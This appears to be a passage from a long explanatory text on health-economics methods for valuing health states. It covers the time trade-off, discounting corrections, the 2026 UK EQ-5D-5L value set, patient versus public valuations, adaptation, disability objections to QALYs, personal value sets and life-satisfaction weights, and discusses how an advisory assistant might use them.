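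Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise attempts to reconstruct what people would choose if they reasoned without error. They treat the 2001 proposal as an example, because it takes expected utility theory as the right standard for decisions and removes departures from it. In their view, this assumes a rational agent inside each person whose preferences are already consistent. They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. But when choices are inconsistent, there is often no way to determine from the theory which one is wrong. For example, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble that offers an 89% chance of the same sum, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance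 of $500,000. Holding both preferences violates expected utility theory.

Probability weighting looks more like the electricity case than loss aversion does, because the weight can be checked against a true probability. Even so, the carpenter may understand that the risk is 10% and still put a special value on certainty. Loss aversion has no such external check. Caring more about losing the life she has than about improving it could be a bias, or it could reflect what matters to her.

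Defenders of correction have some replies. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that analysts can ask for consistent preferences without supposing that an inner rational agent already holds them. Practice may also reduce departures from expected utility. *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2006) found that choices moved towards the theory when people could learn from both thought and experience, but less so when they could only think. People can't gain that experience with the standard gamble, because they would have to risk death repeatedly. *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) found that utilities for money derived from gambles under prospect theory agreed well with people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one amount to another. This somewhat supports the idea that corrected values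 measure more than a willingness to gamble, but it doesn't show that the same holds for health.

Lipman and colleagues avoid calling loss aversion irrational and present their correction as a way to make different methods agree. That is a reasonable aim for research, but anyone who uses the corrected values to recommend treatment has decided that loss aversion should not count. Analysts can at least show the effect of that decision. *The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective* (2025), a Dutch willingness-to-pay study, ran its analysis with and without corrections for probability weighting. An adviser with a single patient can also show her where her answers conflict. If the carpenter still refuses a 20% risk after seeing what her other choices imply, the adviser has much less reason to treat her refusal as an error.

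## Valuing a health state by time trade-off

The time trade-off measures how bad a health state is by the length of life a person would give up to avoid it. It involves no gambling, so if the carpenter's sister dreads small risks of death, her dread doesn't make her back pain look trivial. But her answer now depends on how she feels about years of life, including when they come and who else needs her alive. Both UK value sets for the EQ-5D, the one from the 1990s and the new five-level one, are based on this method. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that NICE has used the new set in its standard analyses since 27 August 2026.

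### The procedure

The respondent imagines living in a health state for ten years and then dying. The interviewer offers a shorter life of x years in full health and changes x until the two lives seem equally good. Suppose the carpenter would choose nine healthy years over ten years with her back pain, would refuse seven, and cannot decide at eight. If each healthy year counts as 1, ten years in pain are worth eight healthy years:

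10 × u(state) = x, so u(state) = x/10 = 0.80

This fails when a respondent would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state, because she would accept even x = 0. The version now used for the five-level EQ-5D, called the composite time trade-off, then changes the question. It places ten healthy years before the ten years in the state and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as the whole twenty:

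10 + 10 × u(state) = x, so u(state) = (x − 10)/10

Someone who settles on seven healthy years values the state at −0.3. To her, spending ten years in that state after ten healthy years is as bad as losing three of the healthy years.

The value cannot fall below −1, which is the value recorded when a person would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the health state that follows. She may think the state is far worse than that, but she has no more years to trade. This limit comes from the task's design, and starting with twenty healthy years instead of ten would allow values down to −2. In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* (Bailey, Jonker and colleagues, 2024), 6.33% of answers were at −1. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), reports that researchers still do not agree on how low negative values should go.

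### The meaning of "worse than dead"

A negative value comes from a choice between imagined lives and does not show that people living in the state want to die. The choice also concerns ten years in the state, but a QALY calculation applies the same value even to a single month.

The added healthy years can also change what the respondent is judging. A mother of young children might accept ten terrible years if the alternative is to die now, because the children need her. If ten healthy years come first, the children are nearly grown when the bad years begin, and she might prefer death to living through them. Cheng and colleagues describe a related complaint about the 1990s survey, that its values for states better and worse than dead may not be comparable around zero because it used a different procedure for each. The composite task still switches questions at zero.

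Theories of well-being interpret a negative value differently. For a hedonist, it should mean that unpleasant experience outweighs pleasant experience. For an objective-list theorist, it should mean that the life's bad features outweigh its good ones. For a preference-satisfaction theorist, it need only mean that the person would rather not have the extra time. A proud man may prefer death to being washed by his children, even if most of his days would be pleasant. A woman in severe pain may want another year to finish a book, though she expects to be miserable for most of it. In both cases, the time trade-off bases the value on the person's preference.

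*Drop Dead* challenges the convention of giving dead a value of 0. The convention is hard to give up because a health service that compares longer lives with healthier ones needs to know when extra time stops being a benefit. But a value of 0 is a claim about well-being only if respondents are judging whether more life in the state would be good for them.

### Discounting later years

Dividing x by ten assumes that every year of life counts the same. Many people care more about the next few years than about later ones, and the years they give up in this task come at the end. If those years matter less to the carpenter, she will give up more of them, and her pain will look worse than it is.

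To correct for this, an analyst replaces each number of years with its discounted total. Let L(T) be the value a person now places on T years in full health. The two formulas become:

u(state) = L(x)/L(10), for states better than dead

u(state) = [L(x) − L(10)]/[L(20) − L(10)], for states worse than dead

At a discount rate of 5% a year, with the first year counted in full, the carpenter's eight healthy years add up to 6.79 and her ten years to 8.11. The corrected value is 6.79/8.11, or about 0.84. The same rate has the opposite effect on negative values.

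| Answer | Raw value | Corrected for 5% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 healthy years equal 10 in the state | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 5 healthy years equal 10 in the state | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 healthy years equal 10 healthy years followed by 10 in the state | −0.50 | −0.72 |
| 0 healthy years equal 10 healthy years followed by 10 in the state | −1.00 | −1.63 |

The negative values fall further below zero because the bad years now come later. A person who discounts the second decade heavily but would still give up healthy years in the first to avoid it must think the state is very bad.

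Leaving out the correction causes a further problem when analysts discount QALYs, as many do. At a 5% discount rate, the carpenter's ten years in pain, valued at the raw 0.80, total 6.49, which is less than the 6.79 for eight healthy years. Yet she said that the two lives were equally good. The analysts have counted her preference for earlier years twice, once through her answer and once through their own discounting. With the corrected value of 0.84, the two totals match. This correction is easier to defend than the one for loss aversion in the standard gamble, because it does not require an adviser to treat her choice as a mistake.

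It is difficult to measure how much each person discounts. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, did so for 150 UK adults. Respondents compared two twenty-year lives. One began in full health and then changed to moderate problems on all five questions, while the other began with those problems and changed to full health at the same time. The interviewers moved the date of the change until the respondent found the two lives equally good. Someone who was indifferent when the change came after eight years cared as much about the first eight years as about the following twelve. By this measure, 124 people gave more weight to earlier years, 17 gave more to later ones, and 9 weighted them equally.

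The researchers also tried to prevent the distortion instead of correcting it afterwards. Before the time trade-off, they asked 72 of the respondents to imagine their lives ten and twenty years ahead with moderate health problems, including where they would be, who would be with them and how they would feel. The other 78 described recent events. Psychologists have found that vividly imagining the future makes people more patient about money and food, but in this study it did not significantly change discounting or the values of the seven health states.

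That result does not rule out a useful effect. Values averaged 0.053 higher in the group that imagined the future, and the range of uncertainty extended above 0.074, the smallest difference the researchers considered important in practice. They also suggest that imagining poor health may not produce the positive feelings that seem to make the exercise work in other settings.

Correcting the answers afterwards had a much larger effect, mainly on severe states. In the group that described recent events, the average for slight pain with slight problems in usual activities rose only from 0.84 to 0.85, while the average for the worst state fell from −0.34 to −0.92. The standard deviation for the worst state also rose from 0.58 to 1.87, so a minority of extreme corrections probably accounts for much of the fall. For example, an answer of −1 becomes −4 if the second decade counts only a quarter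 as much as the first. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that some people like their health to improve over time, which can make them look patient on the measure of discounting. Individual corrections are therefore too unreliable to apply to a value set without also showing the uncorrected results.

### Refusing to trade

Some people will not give up any time to avoid a health state. They answer x = 10, which gives the state a value of 1, the same as full health. In the UK experiment, 84 of 1,050 answers (8%) were of this kind. Many may have been given because the state was too mild to be worth losing several months of life to avoid. Refusing on every question is rarer. In Trinidad and Tobago, only 2 of the 1,079 respondents gave all their states the value of full health.

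A patient who believes that God should decide how long she lives may describe her pain as terrible and still refuse to trade a week of life to be rid of it. A father in similar pain may refuse because his son has a disability and depends on him. In both cases the task counts the pain as harmless, although neither person believes it is.

Lang and colleagues give some evidence on these groups, though it concerns average values, not refusals. Married respondents gave values 0.145 higher than unmarried ones, which would fit a reluctance to leave a spouse. Having children made almost no difference. Religious respondents gave values 0.126 lower, so on average they traded more time, but this result was statistically weak and only 46 people described themselves as religious. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that believers in general refuse to trade, but it also does not show what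 the few people with a firm objection would do.

Whether a refusal is evidence about well-being depends on the patient's reason and on the theory of well-being. Under an unrestricted preference theory, all of these answers count, because the patients prefer the longer life. A version limited to self-regarding wants would exclude one patient's duty to God and the father's concern for his son's care. The father's case is harder if he also wants, for his own sake, to watch the boy grow up. That wish is about his own life, so it counts toward his well-being even on the restricted theory, but it explains why he values the years and is little evidence of how bad the pain is. A hedonist would want to know how the pain feels and would consider all of these refusals poor evidence.

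The same motives can push values down. A woman who would give up five of ten years so that her daughter won't have to nurse her gives the state a value of 0.50, which makes it look much worse than it may be for her. Analysts are less likely to notice her answer, because 0.50 looks like an ordinary value.

Dropping every refusal would remove some sincere judgements that a state is mild, but keeping them raises the average. If 92% of respondents give a state an average of 0.50 and 8% refuse to trade, which scores as 1, the overall average is 0.54, and the measured benefit of curing the condition falls from 0.50 to 0.46. Researchers cannot easily tell afterwards why each respondent refused. An assistant talking to one patient can ask her why. If she objects to shortening her life, it can limit the options it suggests accordingly and still take her pain seriously.

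### The 2026 UK value set

The new UK study, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026), used the composite task with the five-level EQ-5D, which has 3,125 possible states. It replaced an England-only study, *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), which NICE declined to use after reviewers criticised its data and modelling. The new study reports the results of 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of UK adults. ISPOR's summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, dates the interviews to between January and September 2023. Of these, 1,102 were by video and 98 in person.

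| | UK, 1990s | England, 2018 | UK, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Three-level | Five-level | Five-level |
| Respondents | 3,395 | 996 | 1,200 |
| States valued directly | 43 | 86 | 102 |
| Task | Time trade-off | Composite time trade-off and choices between pairs of states | Composite time trade-off |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

The study's protocol, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023), describes the interview. Respondents first practised on life in a wheelchair, then on a better or worse state, chosen so that everyone saw both halves of the task. After three more practice states, each person valued ten states. The interviewer then showed them the states ranked by their answers, with those worse than dead in a different colour, and asked which answers they would reconsider.

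The researchers excluded the answers that respondents flagged and did not ask for new ones. If someone had valued slight pain at 0.40 and severe pain at 0.60, removing the first answer would raise the average for slight pain, while removing the second would lower the average for severe pain. The exclusions can therefore move averages up or down, but they should widen the gap between mild and severe states where people had mixed them up. They do not remove the answers of a respondent who gave up far too many years on every question, because her states would still appear in a sensible order. Refusals to trade also stay in the data unless the respondent wants to reconsider them.

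Interviewers could affect the values too. The software flagged interviews that left out the explanation of states worse than dead or rushed through the tasks, and the team planned to drop an interviewer's data if 40% or more of their interviews were flagged. Reviewers had complained that respondents in the 2018 study seldom used the part of the task for states worse than dead. Better explanations may be one reason the worst state has a much lower value in the new set, though the two studies also differ in their models and their use of choices between pairs.

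In a paired choice, a respondent says which of two health states is better, without trading any time. Rowen and colleagues left these choices out because critics had found the model that combines them with time trade-off data hard to interpret. Bailey and colleagues fitted models for Trinidad and Tobago with and without the paired choices. The worst state had a value of −0.563 in the combined model and −0.607 with the time trade-off alone, a difference of about 0.04.

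The researchers needed a statistical model to estimate values for all 3,125 states from answers about 102 of them. Under the protocol, values were still calculated by subtracting deductions from 1, as in the older set, but there were now twenty possible deductions for particular problems. If the data implied that a worse level of a problem had a higher value than the next milder level, the researchers would merge the two. This keeps the value set logical but can hide cases where respondents saw no difference between "severe" and "extreme".

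The final model was a random-effects Tobit. The random effects allow for some people giving up more years than others on every question, which mostly affects how precisely the model estimates each deduction. The Tobit part handles the floor at −1 by treating an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower". Suppose half the answers for a state are −1 and half are 0. Their simple average is −0.5, but a Tobit model will give a lower estimate because it assumes that some people would have gone below −1 if the task had let them. How much lower depends on the distribution the model assumes for those unobserved answers.

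Respondents also disagree more about severe states than mild ones, and a random-effects Tobit does not adjust for this. In Trinidad and Tobago, Tobit models without such an adjustment gave the worst state a value even lower than −0.607. According to ISPOR, the UK study was limited because no single model could handle every feature of the data. The figure of −0.567 therefore depends partly on which features the researchers chose to handle. The protocol does not correct for discounting. A correction would probably have raised the values of mild states and lowered those of the worst ones.

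According to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, anxiety or depression and usual activities have more influence on the new values than on those from the 1990s, mobility and self-care have less, and pain or discomfort still matters most. Public attitudes to mental illness may have changed in thirty years, but the questionnaire changed as well. The most severe mobility problem used to be "confined to bed" and is now "unable to walk about", which is less severe, so a smaller deduction for it doesn't necessarily mean that people care less about moving around.

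The worst state has a similar value in both sets, but the average across all possible states is much higher in the new one. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, calculate an average of 0.322 for the new set and 0.137 for the old. This change tends to favour treatments that extend life over those that only improve it.

### From years traded to well-being

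The time trade-off fits preference-satisfaction theory best, because the value of a state comes entirely from which life a person would choose. NICE builds this into its rules through its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), which says that values should come from public preferences and a choice-based method. Respondents don't rate how pleasant the ten years would be, so a hedonist can use their answers only as indirect evidence. An objective-list theorist may welcome the five fixed questions but has no reason to weight them by the years people would trade.

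Even under a preference theory, the answers measure well-being only if they meet Hausman's conditions about true beliefs and self-interested choice. Members of the public answer in place of patients and may not know what the health state is like. OHE notes that the task asks people to consider their own health from a personal perspective, but an answer of eight years does not show whether a respondent was thinking of herself, her children or her faith. The analyst must also separate her view of the health state from her view of later years.

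A harder assumption is that a healthy year, the unit of measurement, is worth the same to everyone. Imagine that well-being could be measured directly, and that a healthy year is worth 10 units to the carpenter but only 4 to a lonely widower. Back pain costs each of them 2 units a year. Ten years in pain are then worth 80 units to her, the same as eight healthy years, so her value is 0.80. They are worth 20 units to him, the same as five healthy years, so his is 0.50. The pain harms them equally, yet curing it gains him 0.50 QALYs a year and her only 0.20. This happens because the method measures the loss as a share of what a healthy year is worth to each person, without measuring how much that year is worth.

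Cheng and colleagues cite recent critics who ask whether stated preferences can support the comparisons between people that QALYs require. Even if a health service counts everyone's healthy year equally for fairness, an assistant advising the widower would still need to find out why a healthy year means so little to him.

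## Choosing whose valuations to use

The UK value sets use time trade-off answers from the general public, most of whom had to imagine the health states. Researchers can instead ask patients about the condition they live with, and an adviser can ask the client. *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations* (Wilson, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a near-universal finding that patients mostly value their own health more highly than the public values the same EQ-5D state.

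### The case for each source

Health services mostly use the public's values. The Washington Panel, a US expert group, recommended this in 1996 for decisions about resources. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* lists NICE and the Dutch Health Care Institute as also favouring the public's values. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency, which chooses the medicines the state subsidises, prefers the values of people who have the condition.

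Supporters of public values argue that taxpayers should have a say in how health services spend their money, and that healthy people have no stake in any particular treatment. Supporters of patient values reply that patients know what the condition is like. In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 articles and tentatively concluded that patients are the more accurate source. They point out that the argument about taxpayers concerns who should control spending, not how bad a condition is. They also doubt that patients exaggerate to get treatment, because patients give their conditions higher values, which makes cures look less worthwhile. Kristina Burström, who co-wrote the review, also led the main Swedish study of patients' values, but this does not make the point about taxpayers any less sound.

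A public value set is a poor record of how the public wants money spent. OHE notes that when people are asked how a health service should set priorities near the end of life, many prefer improving quality of life to extending life. But the new UK value set tends to favour treatments that extend life, because its respondents were thinking about their own health.

Arguments about taxes and impartiality don't apply when an assistant advises one person about her own treatment. The assistant has no budget to divide, and her stake in the outcome is the reason for asking what she values. Her expectations may still be mistaken, so what patients report is useful to her.

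### Decision utility and experienced utility

A patient who says how many years of life she would give up to escape her condition is stating a preference, so her answer reflects decision utility even though she knows the condition from experience. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that decision utility is unlikely to yield meaningful data about what different experiences are like. They want economists to measure experienced utility instead, which is how an outcome feels to the people living with it.

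In *QALYs versus Experience*, a 2007 lecture, Kahneman (2008) argues that a sighted person's answer to a time trade-off about blindness mainly measures fear, because the person is not experiencing anything relevant. To measure experience, researchers would record how people feel from moment to moment and add up the results. Five minutes of pain at level 2 would then be as bad as ten minutes at level 1, provided that level 2 is twice as bad.

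In one practical method, people divide a day into episodes and rate their emotions in each. Kahneman's team used it to calculate the share of time in which a person's strongest negative feeling exceeds her strongest positive one. The average for American women was about 18%. This measure only compares a person's feelings with each other, so it doesn't matter if she gives higher ratings overall than her neighbour.

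Asking people afterwards how bad something was gives a different result from asking them during it, as the colonoscopy study found. In another experiment, participants held a hand in painfully cold water, once for 60 seconds and once for 90. In the longer trial, the water warmed by one degree over the last 30 seconds, and up to 80% of participants chose to repeat that trial. A patient's summary of her past year could be misleading in the same way.

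Kahneman once thought that the total of momentary feelings was the right measure of well-being. By the time of the lecture he had moved to a hybrid view, in which both people's feelings and their judgements of their lives matter. The two correlate only moderately, at about 0.4. He recommended collecting several measures and letting policy-makers decide how to weigh them. An analyst who cites him in favour of experienced utility should therefore add that he came to see it as only part of well-being.

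### Patients' ratings of their own condition

Some of the clearest evidence comes from kidney dialysis patients, who in a 1978 study rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether patients' lives felt better than outsiders expected. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week. For a week, the devices beeped at random times, and participants rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

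| Average mood | Patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Expected if on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Expected if never ill | 1.16 | – |

The difference in recorded mood was not statistically significant. The study was too small to reliably detect a difference much below 0.23, so dialysis may lower mood a little, but healthy people expected a far larger effect. Only 35% of the patients approached agreed to take part, but many of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was similar, at 0.74. The patients also overestimated the effect of their illness. They thought they would have been much happier without it, although healthy people's recorded mood was barely higher than their own.

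Kahneman describes a similar study of colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Current patients, former patients whose colostomy had been reversed, and people who had never had one differed little in mood. Yet former patients remembered living with a colostomy as dreadful, and their time trade-off answers implied twice as large a loss as current patients' answers. Former patients know what a colostomy is like, so ignorance of the condition cannot be the only reason for low values.

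Patients do not always value health states more highly than the public does. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which the two groups gave almost identical values to hypothetical states. Patients gave higher values when they rated their own health and the public rated a description. In the time trade-off studies, patients gave lower values than the public. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* reports some evidence that people who have experienced mental illness also give it lower values. Kahneman says that people do not adapt to chronic pain or depression, because both keep drawing their attention. The carpenter who feels cheerful on most days despite her back pain may therefore be unusual, and an assistant should not assume that other patients with chronic pain feel as she does.

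### Explanations for the gap

Part of the gap comes from real adaptation. People with a disability acquire new skills, change their activities and stop thinking about their condition all the time. Kahneman says paraplegics are in a reasonably good mood more than half the time within a month of their accident. He compares paraplegia to a part-time state, because a paraplegic laughing at a joke or enjoying a meal has much the same experience as anyone else doing so.

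Other patients lower their expectations. A man who has given up hope of working again may rate his life highly because he now compares it with far fewer possibilities. He may be content or may only have stopped complaining.

Patients may also use the scale differently, which researchers call response shift. After years of illness, a patient might call a day "very pleasant" that she would once have called "slightly pleasant". Her ratings would rise without any change in how she feels. Riis and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubted it because their earlier work had found a larger gap when the points on the scale were more clearly defined.

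The public may exaggerate the loss. A question about colostomy makes people think about the colostomy and forget the parts of life it doesn't affect. Kahneman calls this the focusing illusion and considers it unavoidable in QALY surveys. Riis and colleagues cite two studies that make the illusion a less plausible explanation of the gap between patients' and the public's valuations, so the public's failure to foresee adaptation may matter more. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that much of the gap comes from the measuring methods.

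An analyst needs to know which explanation applies. The patients' ratings need correcting if patients only use the scale differently, and the public's values need correcting if the public has failed to foresee adaptation. Lowered expectations are harder to deal with because whether they distort a rating depends on what well-being is.

### Adaptation and theories of well-being

A hedonist cares only about how the patients feel. If people on dialysis feel almost as good as healthy people, the illness reduces their well-being only slightly while they live with it, whether they adapted by learning new skills or by expecting less. The hedonist would reject any part of a high rating that comes from patients using the scale differently, because that part reflects no change in feeling.

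An objective-list theorist would look at how the person adapted. Helgesson and colleagues quote the example of a former cyclist, now paraplegic, who still cannot walk but has regained physical exercise by doing aerobics in a wheelchair. A man who has merely stopped wanting to exercise still lacks that good, and some writers compare him to a contented slave, who lacks freedom however happy he is. On this view, the public's lower value may reflect a loss that the patient no longer notices.

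Preference-satisfaction theory gives no single answer, because preferences change with health. Suppose that before he was paralysed, the cyclist wanted above all to ride, and that he now cares just as much about his wheelchair workouts. To work out how much he has lost under this theory, we need a rule for choosing between his old and new wishes. The dialysis patients raise another difficulty, because they felt well but believed they would have been much happier without the disease. If that belief is false, a theorist who counts only informed preferences would ask whether the patients would want a cure as strongly after learning the truth.

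People seem to want health for more than its effect on mood. Adler and Dolan (2008), in *Introducing a "Different Lives" Approach to the Valuation of Health and Well-Being*, asked 72 students in London and Philadelphia to rank imaginary lives that differed in income, length, mobility and the share of time spent in a good mood. Being able to move around freely affected the rankings more than being in a good mood 95% of the time instead of 80%. The sample was small, and a bigger difference in mood could have reversed the result. But the students cared about mobility even when the description already specified how happy they would be.

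### Sweden's experience-based value sets

Burström, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*, used postal surveys from two Swedish regions. About 45,000 people filled in the three-level EQ-5D and answered a ten-year time trade-off question about their current health. The researchers estimated how much each health problem lowered the values people gave. The table applies these estimates to the patient with extreme anxiety, moderate pain and some problems with usual activities.

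| | UK public, 1990s | Swedes rating their own health |
|---|---|---|
| No problems on any question | 1 | 0.969 |
| The patient before treatment (11223) | 0.255 | 0.583 |
| The patient without anxiety (11221) | 0.760 | 0.834 |
| Worst state (33333) | −0.594 | 0.340 |

Suppose a health service can either relieve a patient's anxiety for four years or give him three extra years of life in his present state. With the UK values, relief gains 2.02 QALYs and the extra years gain 0.77. With the Swedish values, relief gains 1.00 and the extra years gain 1.75, so the recommendation changes from relief to the extra years.

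The relative importance of the problems also differs between the sets. The UK set deducts 0.123 for moderate pain and 0.036 for some problems with usual activities. The Swedish set deducts 0.035 and 0.101, so it would give the carpenter's lost work more weight than her pain. Among severe problems, anxiety or depression has the largest deduction in the Swedish set, at 0.208, compared with 0.090 for pain.

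The two studies differ in more than their respondents' experience. The Swedish question used a line from 0 to 10 years, so nobody could give their own health a negative value. That alone would raise the values of severe states. Only 50 respondents had the most severe mobility problem, and people confined to bed may be less likely to return a postal survey. Respondents still had to imagine full health, which some had not known for years.

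The Swedish agency had recommended experience-based values since 2003, but Burström and colleagues found that Swedish analysts mostly kept using the UK set. Sweden now has competing sets for the five-level questionnaire. Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States*, again used people's valuations of their own health, while Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, interviewed 785 members of the public about imagined states. An auditor who reads that an assistant uses "Swedish values" therefore needs to know which set it uses. Other researchers derive weights from life-satisfaction ratings instead of asking people to trade years of life for better health.

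### The disability objection

In a hypothetical case, two people will die without the same treatment and will live ten years with it. One has no other health problems, and the other has a permanent disability that causes some problems with walking. With the older UK values, treatment gains 10 QALYs for the first and 8.5 for the second. A service that has one treatment to give and aims only to maximise QALYs must let the disabled person die. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because people who are already unfortunate in their health get lower priority for life-saving treatment for that reason.

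The objection holds even if the public has not misjudged the disability. The Swedish values narrow the difference to 9.7 against 9.0, but the disabled person still loses. Valuing her life as equal to full health would remove the difference, but then preventing or curing the disability would gain no QALYs. Helgesson and colleagues found that both sides therefore claim to protect patients, since high values favour extending patients' lives and low values favour curing them. *Health and happiness research topics* notes that many people resist the idea that a cure has no value once someone has adapted.

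One reply is to give every added year of life the same weight, whatever the patient's condition. The two people above would then gain the same amount from treatment. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organisation that assesses medicines, reports such a measure alongside QALYs. That measure still counts improvements in quality during the years a patient would have lived anyway, so curing the disability would count as a benefit.

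Because the measure values all added years equally, it ignores differences in their quality. Suppose two cancer drugs each add two years of life, but one causes constant nausea during that time. The measure gives both drugs the same score for those years, although any patient would choose the one without nausea. If the budget is fixed, giving more weight to survival also leaves less money for treatments such as pain relief, which many disabled people need. The measure is a defensible way to treat citizens equally, but a poor guide for a patient choosing between treatments.

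US law restricts QALYs largely because of this objection. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage or payment. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials negotiating Medicare drug prices may not use research in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as worth less. A 2024 regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibits organisations that receive money from the federal health department, including most hospitals, from denying or limiting treatment by using a measure that gives less value to extending life because of disability.

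These rules restrict only particular uses of QALYs. In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the ban across federal health programmes, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. The Section 504 regulation could apply to an assistant that helps a hospital decide whom to treat. Seventeen states challenged the wider regulation in court in September 2024, so a developer should check its current status before relying on it.

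Low public valuations of disability and chronic illness can harm people who live with them even when nobody is rationing care. Suppose an operation would either restore the anxious patient to full health or kill him. An assistant that maximises expected QALYs would recommend it at any risk of death below about 75% with the UK values, but only below about 40% with the Swedish ones. Riis and colleagues warn that people who underestimate adaptation may choose unnecessarily risky surgery, and an assistant that relies on the public's values could encourage them to do so.

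### Personal value sets

An assistant could avoid both averages by building a value set for the person it advises. Schneider, Devlin and colleagues did this for 874 people in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (2024), using an online survey that took a median of eight minutes. Respondents first say how much health a person with slight, moderate or severe problems has left, from 0% to 100%. They then give 100 points to the most important of the five EQ-5D areas and score the others against it. Finally, they compare health states with being dead, which fixes the zero point.

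Suppose the carpenter thinks moderate problems leave 50% of health. She gives 100 points each to usual activities and pain, 80 to mobility, and 60 each to self-care and anxiety. The total is 400, so usual activities and pain each have a weight of 0.25. With moderate problems in both, her loss is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.25. She considers a life with no mobility problems but extreme problems in everything else equal to being dead. That state has a loss of 0.80, so the value of her health with back pain is 1 − 0.25/0.80, or about 0.69.

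A novelist with the same EQ-5D answers might give only 20 points to usual activities and 100 each to self-care and anxiety. If everything else is the same, the value is about 0.81. A national value set would give both people the same value.

The survey suggests that such differences are common. The state with moderate problems in all five areas had an average value of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.38. For the worst state, individual values ranged from −9.42 to 1. Together, age, sex, education, income, religion, health and the other recorded characteristics explained only about 8% of the variation between people. An assistant therefore can't learn much about a user's values from her demographic profile and has to ask her.

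The researchers tested the personal value sets on three choices between health states that they had not used to build the sets. The sets predicted 78% of the choices correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to 68% when the two states had similar values. The sets are therefore accurate enough to start a conversation about treatment but not to replace it. The survey also assumed that "moderate" means the same loss in every area, and it asked people for ratings and points rather than making them give something up, as a time trade-off would. Its sample was younger and better educated than the UK population, which matters for a national average but much less for a method that builds a separate value set for each person.

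A personal value set can still contain the errors that Kahneman attributes to the public. Most respondents had no health problems or only slight ones, so they were imagining the severe states. A woman deciding whether to start dialysis may give it a very low value because she expects to be miserable. An assistant could tell her what moods the patients in the Michigan study reported, explain that she might not adapt as well as they did, and then ask her again. If she still gives dialysis a low value because she cares about travelling or working long hours, the patients' good moods do not show that she is mistaken.

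## Valuing outcomes by life satisfaction

Personal value sets still rely on people's predictions about illness. Researchers can avoid these predictions by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives and asking separately about their health, money and other circumstances. They then calculate how much lower the satisfaction ratings are among people with a given problem. Respondents don't have to say how many years of life they would give up, what risk of death they would accept or how much the problem bothers them. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guide to appraising public spending, notes that the resulting values rest on past experience rather than predictions.

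### From ratings to weights

UK surveys ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The analyst then fits an equation to the answers:

rating = a + b₁ × pain + b₂ × anxiety + … + c × log(income) + other circumstances + error

The pain and anxiety variables are 1 for people who have the problem and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b₂ is the average difference in rating between people with and without anxiety who are alike on the equation's other variables. If b₂ is −1.34, anxiety gets a weight of 1.34 points.

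That figure comes from *Using Happiness to Value Health* (Dolan, 2011), which analysed answers from 1,173 US adults who rated their lives from 0 to 6 and completed the three-level EQ-5D. Converted to a 0 to 10 scale, ratings were 1.34 points lower with moderate anxiety or depression, 0.21 lower with moderate pain, and 0.18 lower with some problems in usual activities. The carpenter has moderate pain and some problems in usual activities, so the equation predicts that she would rate her life about 0.4 points below a similar person in full health. Halving household income went with a similar fall of 0.37 points. The method can therefore measure health and money problems in the same unit, which the QALY cannot do.

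The analyst also doesn't need a fixed list of health questions. Dolan points out that an equation can include energy, or anything else that surveys record, without asking respondents to weigh all these things together. A trial could compare the life-satisfaction ratings of treated and untreated patients without describing their health at all. The retired woman who sees no purpose in her days can report no problems on the EQ-5D and may still rate her life satisfaction as low.

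### Mental health and mobility

The table shows Dolan's estimates next to the deductions in the older UK value set. Slides from the Paul-Martini-Stiftung, a German medical foundation, list that value set in full. "Mood yesterday" is the average of people's positive feelings minus the average of their negative ones. The UK scale runs from dead to full health and the US scales run from the lowest possible answer to the highest, so values can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

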